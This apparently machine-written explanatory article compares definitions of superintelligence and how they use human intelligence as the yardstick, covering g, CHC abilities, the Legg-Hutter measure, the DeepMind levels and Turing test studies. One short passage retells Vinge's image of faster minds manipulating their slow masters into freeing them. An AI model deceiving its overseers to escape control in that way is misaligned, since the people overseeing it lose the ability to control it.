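# Human general intelligence as the benchmark for superintelligence

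## What does it mean to call human intelligence general?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. This wording is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. A domain is a field of related tasks, such as chess, cooking or predicting protein structures. Because the definition uses people as its measure, its meaning depends on what people can do. Human intelligence is usually described as general, meaning that people can learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

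General intelligence lets an ordinary adult cook dinner from whatever is left in the fridge, argue with a landlord, learn the rules of chess from a niece and plan a train journey with two changes, all in a single week. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess but do none of the rest. AI researchers call such a program a narrow system, meaning one that performs well in one or a few domains and cannot work outside them. A later example is AlphaGo, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates as superhuman at the board game Go and not competent at anything else.

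Some researchers deny that human intelligence is general in any strict sense. The literature uses "general" with at least three meanings, so it helps to know which one is in dispute before trying to settle the question.

### Having many skills and being able to learn new ones

The plainest sense of "general" is breadth, the number and variety of things someone can already do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, used this sense in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview with Patel, when he defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. He conceded that nobody will ever write down the complete list. His practical test is to collect a wide range of tasks with human scores for each, then invite people to look for something that humans typically manage and the machine does not. If they search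 hard and find nothing, he would accept that the machine is probably an artificial general intelligence.

Breadth of skill doesn't show how the skills were acquired, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues matters a great deal. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that could have served for many other skills, so strong play is decent evidence of a person's intelligence. It is not evidence of a chess program's intelligence, because the designers may have supplied the skill directly. Chollet wrote that with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill at one task as they like without making it able to handle a different one. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

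A system can be general in one of these senses without being general in the other. A child has few skills but picks up new ones quickly. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has a great many skills, but that doesn't show how well it learns new ones. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guessed in August 2025 that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was still less general at reasoning than a human child, although it could recite from more textbooks. The guess was an impression that no test supported, but it is right to distinguish general reasoning from the amount a system can recite.

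Generality is also easy to confuse with sheer ability. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separated the two by sorting problems according to difficulty. They plot an agent's success rate, ψ, against difficulty, h, and define its capability as the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

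Generality depends on how an agent's success changes with the difficulty of the problem. A fully general agent solves everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it, whatever the subject. An agent that excels in some subjects and fails in others at the same level of difficulty is a specialist.

Their worked example compares two agents that each average 0.625 over six tasks. When the items are sorted by difficulty, the second agent looks more general, because it answers easy items consistently and drops off sharply on hard ones. The first is erratic at every level of difficulty and never solves an item from one of the four subject areas. Task scores alone suggest the opposite ranking, since the first agent gets at least some marks on every task and the second fails two outright. On this account, an assistant that could do all simple things but nothing harder would be general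 but not very capable, while a superintelligence would need to be both general and capable.

### The g factor

Psychologists had a technical meaning for "general intelligence" long before AI researchers took up the phrase. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination. Every pair of subjects correlated positively, meaning that children who did well in one tended to do well in the others. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.51 even between mathematics and music. Psychologists call this pattern the "positive manifold" and have found it in one battery of tests after another.

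The g factor summarizes this pattern as one number per person. To compute it, a researcher gives K tests to a large group, rescales the scores so that each test has the same average and spread, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The researcher then uses these correlations to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum, called the first principal component, is the simplest version of g. A person's g score is their own total under those weights.

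If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, g accounts for a share λ₁/K of all the variation in scores. Where every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share works out as

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Spearman's fifteen correlations average about 0.61. If six tests all correlated at that level, g would account for roughly two thirds of the variation in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, its share would fall to one sixth, which is no more than any single test contributes. In human test batteries, g usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

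Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain it. The regularity is well established, but researchers dispute whether the capacity exists. Process overlap theory, which *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out, explains the regularity without such a capacity. It holds that each test item draws on several mental processes, and that different tests share enough of them to make the scores correlate. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* points out that even John Carroll, who did as much as anyone to establish g, wondered in print whether it might be a "mathematical artifact".

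The more important limit for the comparison with superintelligence is that g describes differences between people. Suppose all adults had exactly the same ability at everything. Their scores would not vary, so no test would correlate with any other and there would be no g factor to extract. Yet each of them could still cook, argue, learn chess and plan a journey. Test designers discard questions that everyone can answer, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note, because such questions do not separate one person from another. Much of what people have in common therefore never enters the calculation.

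A g factor can also appear in animals that are much less versatile than people. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which mice performed five learning tasks. Performance correlated across all five, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variance, close to the human figure. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists similar reports for dogs and non-human primates.

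The same goes for machines. Krakauer treated 19 language models like people taking a test made up of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) and found that a single component explained 90 percent of the variance in their scores. His sample was small, and he warns that newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which raises the correlations. The 90 percent means that a model's score on one of those five benchmarks was a good guide to its scores on the rest, not that language models are more general than human beings.

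Psychologists who want an inventory of human abilities rather than a single score mostly use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It arranges abilities on three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones, such as associative memory or deduction, at the bottom. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* counts more than 80 narrow abilities and names eight broad ones that typically appear. The full theory now recognises 17 broad abilities, according to *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*.

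| Broad ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Comprehension–knowledge | Understanding and using what one has learned from schooling, experience and culture |
| Fluid reasoning | Solving new problems for which no learned method is ready |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and manipulating it |
| Learning efficiency | Taking in and storing new information |
| Retrieval fluency | Calling up stored knowledge quickly and easily |
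| Visual processing | Perceiving images and reasoning about shapes and space |
| Auditory processing | Telling sounds apart and working with speech and music |
| Processing speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly |

This list comes much closer than g to describing the breadth of human intelligence, but it shares one weakness with g. Researchers built it largely by factor analysis of ability tests, so it is most reliable for abilities that differ between people and that someone has devised a test for.

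### Why exceeding people at one task is not enough

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any human, but nobody calls it a superintelligence. AlphaFold is a harder case because its task used to occupy highly trained scientists. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges it more accurate than the most capable scientists. But AlphaFold cannot write a grant application or learn to write one.

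In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind drew up a widely used grid that rates systems separately by performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. On this grid, a system can perform better without becoming more general. Calculator software is in the narrow column at the level "No AI", and AlphaFold is in the same column at the top level, for systems that outperform every human.

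A collection of ten thousand narrow systems would be broad in the sense of having many skills. On Chollet's view, it would still lack intelligence, because when it met a task its designers had not foreseen, the designers rather than the system would have to acquire the new skill.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that roughly matches a human being across most cognitive tasks. An example would be a single program that could take over an office manager's varied desk work and learn the next job as readily as she would. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. An example would be a program that was better at research than a drug company's whole research staff and better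 at diplomacy than a foreign ministry.

### The three choices

The office manager and the foreign ministry are both reference humans, the people a definition compares the machine with. Anyone who defines AGI or superintelligence by comparison with people has to decide which humans to use, which tasks to count and how large a margin to require.

Published definitions differ widely in which humans they compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one well-educated adult and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because many real-world abilities mature only with age and education. Yudkowsky and Soares compare "superhuman" AI with the smartest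 individuals, and superintelligence with real-world groups as well. A claim that AI has passed "human level" therefore means little until the speaker specifies which humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates Hendrycks and colleagues highly for doing so.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the CHC list into ten equally weighted domains, leaving out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine out of ten for general knowledge, and zero for storing new long-term memories. On a list limited to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, it would have scored 97 percent. Burnell and colleagues also use ten categories, but theirs include social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking),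 which are not listed separately among the eight broad abilities in the table above. A system could therefore do well on one list and poorly on the other.

The margin by which a system must outperform humans separates AGI from superintelligence, but it is the least specified part of their definitions. Percentages work well enough for levels near the human range. In the DeepMind grid, a system is competent if it outperforms half of people, expert at 90 percent and virtuoso at 99 percent. Burnell and colleagues likewise distinguish a system above the median in all ten faculties from one at the 99th percentile in all ten. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, allow that top humans may still win at a few tasks against a "superhuman" AI. But the percentage of people outperformed cannot exceed 100, so a machine slightly better than the best human gets the same score as one that is far better, and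 "greatly exceeds" has to mean far better.

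## How have definitions of superintelligence used humans as the yardstick?

The idea of superintelligence has included a wide margin over humans from the start. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later authors changed which humans the machine is compared with, which tasks count and how large the margin must be, often because they used the term for a different purpose.

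### From "any man however clever" to "virtually all domains"

Good's definition covers every person ("any man however clever") and everything people do with their minds ("all the intellectual activities"). The machine therefore has to beat the world champion at chess, the best living economist at economics and the best translator at translation. Nobody has ever been that good at everything, so the reference human is a composite of the best person at each activity.

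Good used the breadth of his definition in an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at every such activity can also design machines better than its own designers could. Its successors can do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires only a machine that is superior at designing machines and at the skills that work draws on, but the definition also requires superiority at other activities, including translation and economics.

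Good never quantified "far", but he guessed at the cost and value of an ultraintelligent machine. A speaker on British television had said in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be worth the cost, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

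The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition but used a much less demanding one himself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of "entities with greater than human intelligence", without specifying the tasks, which humans he meant, or how much greater the intelligence had to be. He wanted to predict when something smarter than people would start to drive technical progress and older ways of predicting the future would stop working. The kind of entity hardly mattered for that purpose, and he listed four candidates: a computer, a computer network together with its users, a person closely linked to a computer, and a person whose intellect biologists have improved.

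Three of those candidates include people, which makes it harder to use humans as the yardstick. Vinge remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. A machine must therefore perform much better to surpass a human who can use the workstation than one who has only a pencil.

Vinge also distinguished two ways a mind could surpass humans. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and judged that within a few years of the captives' time, they would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, and Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. An advantage in speed is easier to express as a number than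 an advantage in quality, which most later definitions describe only with an adverb.

Nick Bostrom's early definition returned to Good's comparison with the most intelligent humans. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. Unlike Good's "all", "practically" allows a few exceptions. The named fields exclude a machine that excels at mathematics but has poor social skills. Brains were a natural unit for this paper because Bostrom estimated the human brain's capacity, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and forecast when computer hardware would match it.

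He also ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book). This definition replaced "smarter" in his earlier wording with "cognitive performance", which an observer can check without a theory of what smartness is. It also replaced the best brains with "humans", which is less precise because it could mean typical people or exceptional ones. Another passage of Bostrom's resolves the ambiguity by comparing superintelligences with "the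 best current human minds" across many very general domains. Yorick Wilks (2019), an AI researcher critical of Bostrom, quoted that version in a lecture and noted that "many domains" is meant to exclude narrow systems.

The word "current" limits the comparison to people as they are now, leaving out descendants with better schools or better brains. The 2014 book also relaxed the rule about groups by allowing a collective form of superintelligence alongside faster minds and qualitatively better ones. Existing companies still fall short, because the collective would have to vastly outperform any thinking system that exists today.

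In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem. Prediction means working out what will happen, and steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. A chess player does both when she foresees her opponent's reply and picks the move that leads to mate. This definition doesn't depend on a list of subjects, so people can apply it without deciding whether general wisdom is a field.

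They also exempted problems on which there is little room to improve on human performance. This fixes a fault in the older wordings, because no machine could "greatly exceed" people at something they already do perfectly. For example, a careful child can at least draw every game of noughts and crosses, no matter how intelligent the opponent is.

### A measure that leaves humans out

Shane Legg, whose test for AGI appeared in the previous section, had earlier tried to do without the human yardstick altogether. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a score for any agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them:

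Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols stand for the following:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments, which means every task that a computer program could simulate, with a reward attached to what happens.
- μ is one of those environments.
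- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 bits has half that. With the standard encoding of programs, the weights sum to at most 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

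An example with three environments, of 1, 2 and 3 bits, shows how the sum works. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose agent A earns 0.8 in the simplest environment, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the last. Its score is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. Agent B earns 0.6 in all three, so its score is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. B scores higher overall, although A does better in the simplest environment. If A then learns to earn 0.1 in the third environment, its score rises to 0.5125, which is still below B's.

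In this sense, the measure makes intelligence a continuum. Even a slight improvement raises an agent's score, and at no point does the agent become a different kind of thing. A human would have a score too, but nothing in the formula makes that score special. The measure also limits the credit for narrow skill without referring to domains. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe. If the shortest one were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to a system's score.

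Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score as the theoretical background for their own definitions. They place AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Hutter that by definition gets the highest possible score, at the top of the scale. No computer can run AIXI, but increasingly powerful systems could approximate it. AGI and superintelligence are two regions lower on the scale. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need to fix the exact borders of these regions, as long as the two are well apart.

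The measure has serious problems as a practical yardstick. No general method exists for computing K, so nobody can work out the score of a person or a machine. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language can lengthen or shorten a description by up to a fixed number of bits, and each bit halves or doubles the corresponding weight. These changes can reverse the ranking of two agents.

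A deeper problem is that a task's simplicity is a poor guide to how much people care about it. Comforting a bereaved friend, for example, is very complex to specify, so it gets almost no weight. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the set to tasks of present or future human interest as a remedy. The definition would then depend on humans again, this time to choose the tasks. They also caution that the score can be smooth even if a real system's progress looks uneven when people compare it with humans task by task.

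### Percentiles of skilled adults

The 2023 DeepMind grid from the previous section also measures AI systems against people. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues designed its levels to help developers and policymakers describe progress, so they defined each one by the share of people a system outperforms.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
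| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. Without that condition, the percentiles would not show how good someone is at an uncommon skill. More than 99 percent of people cannot speak Danish, so an ordinary Danish-speaking child would rank as a virtuoso.

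In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. They placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level, and no system at any higher general level. They reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at level 5.

That top level, level 5, drops the requirement that the machine surpass humans by a wide margin. Good's 1965 definition required it to be far ahead and Bostrom's required it to be much smarter, but a system qualifies for level 5 if it is even slightly better than the best person at most tasks.

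### Thirty thousand experts with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues kept the grid's Competent level as their definition of AGI, which means a system that performs at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are and fall short of AGI because of the tasks they do poorly.

Their definition of superintelligence sets a much higher standard. It compares the system with hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group about the size of a specialized research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform such groups on virtually all the tasks and domains that people care about, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For example, it would have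 about one year to outperform 30,000 experts who had put in a total of 300,000 years of work.

Genewein and colleagues chose a large organization as the benchmark partly because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is unclear whether that is one mind or a workforce. Comparing the machine with an organization avoids having to decide. Bostrom had earlier objected that organizations are bad at many things one person does well, such as conversation. Genewein and colleagues address this in a footnote, which requires the machine to beat the best that people drawn from the entire human population could achieve, through either the best individual or a group of the ideal size. For a sonnet that is probably one poet, and for a new airliner it is thousands of engineers.

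The definition is unusual in limiting humans to 2010 technology. People get more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a definition that compares machines with "humans" without giving a date has a threshold that moves. Genewein and colleagues cite a software project that used AI to translate 500,000 lines of code from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A programming team with that kind of help is much harder to outperform than the same team was in 2010. In the extreme case, humans could build a superintelligence and have it do any task for them, so no machine could ever count as exceeding them. The group in the definition can't do this, because ten years and 2010 technology would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

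Fixing the tools at their 2010 level keeps the comparison the same from year to year, much as quoting wages in 2010 prices does, but the standard reflects less and less of what people can do with current tools. By 2040, a machine could far exceed the 2010 standard, and so count as a superintelligence under the definition, yet still perform worse than an ordinary engineering firm using 2040 tools.

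The bar also can't be tested directly, because nobody will isolate 30,000 experts for a decade with old laptops. A judge would have to estimate what the experts might have achieved, perhaps from the record of real industries and research programmes of the time, and two reasonable judges could disagree widely. That uncertainty is acceptable in a discussion of where AI may be heading, which is what Genewein and colleagues wanted the definition for, but it would make the definition a poor basis for a law.

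They considered an alternative definition that doesn't depend on a date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. After Deep Blue's victory, machines had overtaken people at chess by the ordinary comparison. But for some years a strong player working with a program could still do better than the program alone, so machines did not yet meet the obsolescence definition.

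Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than the other one, possibly a much higher one, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might keep adding something useful far into the superintelligent range. It could also be misread as saying that humans would be obsolete. They would be far from it, because even if they could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to get results from the machine that humans find worthwhile. The second reason is more about the name than the test, and a less dramatic name would fix it. The first is stronger, because the threshold would again move, rising whenever people found better ways of working with AI.

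### The word in public documents

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introductory text describes the technology as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is recognizably Bostrom's definition, but "all humans" can mean either each human individually or all of them working together, which is a far higher bar. A regulator enforcing the ban would have to choose between these readings, although signatories did not.

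The United States government now uses the term "super intelligence" without a human yardstick. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that President Trump had signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A week earlier, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had reported the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Trump said the new name better reflected what the technology can do and that "the word super is the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

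For now, the order changes the name but not the meaning. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that "Super Intelligence" means whatever "artificial intelligence" already means in federal statute. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Humans set the objectives and supply some of the inputs, but the system doesn't have to be better than them at anything, so a film recommendation website or a spam filter would qualify.

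The order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes, so statutes still say "artificial intelligence". But the order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to consider. The proposal has to address whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current one. If Congress replaced the current definition with one that required a system to outperform people across the board, laws that now cover film recommendation systems would cover very few systems, or none. If the new definition didn't compare systems with humans, "super intelligence" would still mean AI in general.

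On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Its commitments are meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted by Arnold & Porter. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Whether the accord applies to a company therefore depends on how its models compare with other models, and a frontier model could be well below or well above human level.

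### One system, ten definitions

The table sets out the choices side by side.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Vinge, 1993 | Humans, unspecified | Unspecified | Any |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Nobody | All computable environments, the simplest counting most | No threshold |
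| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, or the best current minds | Virtually all domains of interest | Great |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5, 2023 | Every human | Most cognitive tasks | Any |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human, and in their online supplement groups as well | Almost every prediction and steering problem with room for improvement | Much |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
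| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts, ten years, 2010 tools | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, about ten times faster |
| US executive order, 2026 | Nobody | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | None |

A hypothetical system called Marlow is far better than the best living person at almost everything people do with their minds, from proving theorems to calming an angry customer, though half a dozen living poets still write funnier limericks. Marlow is also weak on very large projects. It can run as thousands of copies, but they all make the same mistakes and so fail to catch one another's. In a year, they design a worse airliner than 30,000 engineers would have designed in ten years with the tools of 2010.

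Marlow is a superintelligence by Vinge's definition and both of Bostrom's, and it is at the top level of the DeepMind grid. Good's definition, read literally, excludes it, because a machine must surpass humans in "all" intellectual activities, and writing limericks is surely one. Good would probably have dismissed this objection, since Marlow can certainly design machines.

The airliner case is a bigger obstacle to calling Marlow superintelligent. It excludes Marlow from Genewein and colleagues' category, and from Yudkowsky and Soares's once they count groups, although the sentence in their book would include it. Marlow would also fail the obsolescence test, because a few thousand engineers working with it would catch errors that its copies miss. Whether the proposed ban applies depends on how the regulator interprets "all humans". Legg and Hutter's measure would give Marlow a high score,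 if anyone could compute it, but would not determine whether it is superintelligent. The executive order's wording is broad enough to classify both Marlow and a spam filter as a "super intelligence".

If Marlow were only slightly better than the best person at each task, it would still count as superintelligent under Vinge's definition and stay at the top level of the grid. It would not meet the definitions given by Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, or the Statement on Superintelligence.

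## Why might a much smarter mind seem ordinary in everyday conversation?

A brilliant person sounds like everyone else when talking about the weather or a meal, because an ordinary mind can handle that kind of talk just as well. A superintelligence might sound ordinary for the same reason. If a neighbour remarked that it looked like rain, Marlow, the hypothetical system that outdoes the best living person at almost everything, might agree that the washing had better come in. Anyone else on the street would have answered much the same, so the neighbour would probably not be impressed. This is one of two common ways to picture superintelligence, along with the comparison to a dog that knows about its dinner but not how it got there.

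The comparison is an illustration and seems to have no single author, but a story about the mathematician John von Neumann is similar. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that von Neumann would talk with Teller's three-year-old son as an equal, and Teller sometimes wondered whether he did the same with everyone else. Von Neumann was presumably adjusting to his listener out of tact. But even a speaker who doesn't adjust will reveal little of their intelligence if the subject is easy enough.

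### Easy questions and the ceiling

A spelling test made up of three-letter words would give a novelist and a typical ten-year-old the same full marks. This is a ceiling effect, the failure of a test to separate strong performers because all of them score near the maximum. Test designers have a simple formula that shows how it arises, the one-parameter item response model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

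P is the probability that a person gets a question, or item, right. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. Suppose an ordinary person has ability 0, a brilliant person 3 and a far more capable mind 6.

| Ability | Easy item (difficulty −3) | Hard item (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
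| 6 | 0.9999 | 0.953 |

The gap in ability between the brilliant person and the far more capable mind is the same in both columns, but it makes a difference of 45 percentage points on the hard item and about a quarter of a point on the easy one. The brilliant person gets roughly one easy item in 400 wrong and the more capable mind one in 8,100, so a listener would have to count mistakes over thousands of remarks to tell them apart.

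Hard items also have a ceiling. A mind with ability 9 would get the hard item right 99.8 percent of the time, which is not much better than 95.3 percent. AI benchmarks have the same problem once the leading models score near the maximum.

Real small talk probably reveals even less about intelligence than the model implies. The model assumes that each item has a right answer, but almost any reply to a remark about the weather will do. A reply can also be too clever for the occasion. A long explanation of atmospheric convection is a poor response to "looks like rain", even though it shows more knowledge than a simple reply would.

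The way people use chatbots hints at the same ceiling. In December 2025, CMSWire quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the main thing consumers wanted was "not more IQ", although businesses still wanted more of it. This would make sense if the models could already handle most household questions. But it is weak evidence, because consumers might notice an improvement in intelligence and still care more about something else.

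### Judging strangers from brief samples

The Realistic Accuracy Model is one account of when people can judge strangers accurately from short samples of behaviour, which psychologists call thin slices. As *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* summarizes it, a judge can assess a trait accurately only if the other person does something relevant to it in the judge's presence, and the judge notices this and interprets it correctly. A chat about dinner usually doesn't meet the first condition, because the brilliant person does nothing that requires brilliance. A harder conversation can still fail to meet the last one if the judge cannot follow what the other person is saying.

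Quick impressions carry some information. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* reports a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which Ambady and Rosenthal compared strangers' impressions from brief observations with outcomes such as teachers' effectiveness and supervisors' evaluations. The correlation was 0.39, so the impressions accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in outcomes. But this result is a poor guide to how well strangers would judge intelligence from small talk, because a short clip of someone teaching shows some of the skill being judged, while small talk usually shows nothing of skills such as mathematics.

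Listening for longer might not help. Ambady and Rosenthal found no relation between the length of the sample and the accuracy of predictions, and *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of thin-slice research, notes that little is known about how length affects accuracy in judging people. Under the item response model, extra minutes of equally easy talk would add very little information.

Listeners also judge intelligence by things that have nothing to do with ability. Past research cited in *Sounding Black or White* found that both Black and White listeners rated Black speakers lower than White speakers on intelligence, confidence and ambition. If a voice can lower a listener's estimate of someone's intelligence, a polished manner like a chatbot's can presumably raise it.

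### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed using conversation to decide whether a machine is intelligent. In his imitation game, now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Turing wanted the questions to range over almost every field of human activity, including chess and mathematics, so he had in mind something much more demanding than small talk.

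Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled version of the Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. In each of the 1,023 games they analysed, an interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The AI systems were three large language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The study tested two of the language models both with minimal instructions and with a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and rarely writes more than a few words. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

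| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent. Interrogators usually saw through ELIZA, so they could spot a poor imitation. But when GPT-4.5 used the persona, they judged it to be human more often than they did the real people.

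These verdicts are a poor measure of ability. Interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o can write working software and summarize a legal contract, while ELIZA follows a short script of rules. GPT-4.5's score doubled when Jones and Bergen gave it the persona, but the persona didn't make it more capable. If anything, they hid some of its ability by telling it in the prompt that it did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to.

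Most of the conversations were easy. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Asking about the weather was among the least effective ways to identify the human. Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre or used a known trick to make a language model ignore its instructions.

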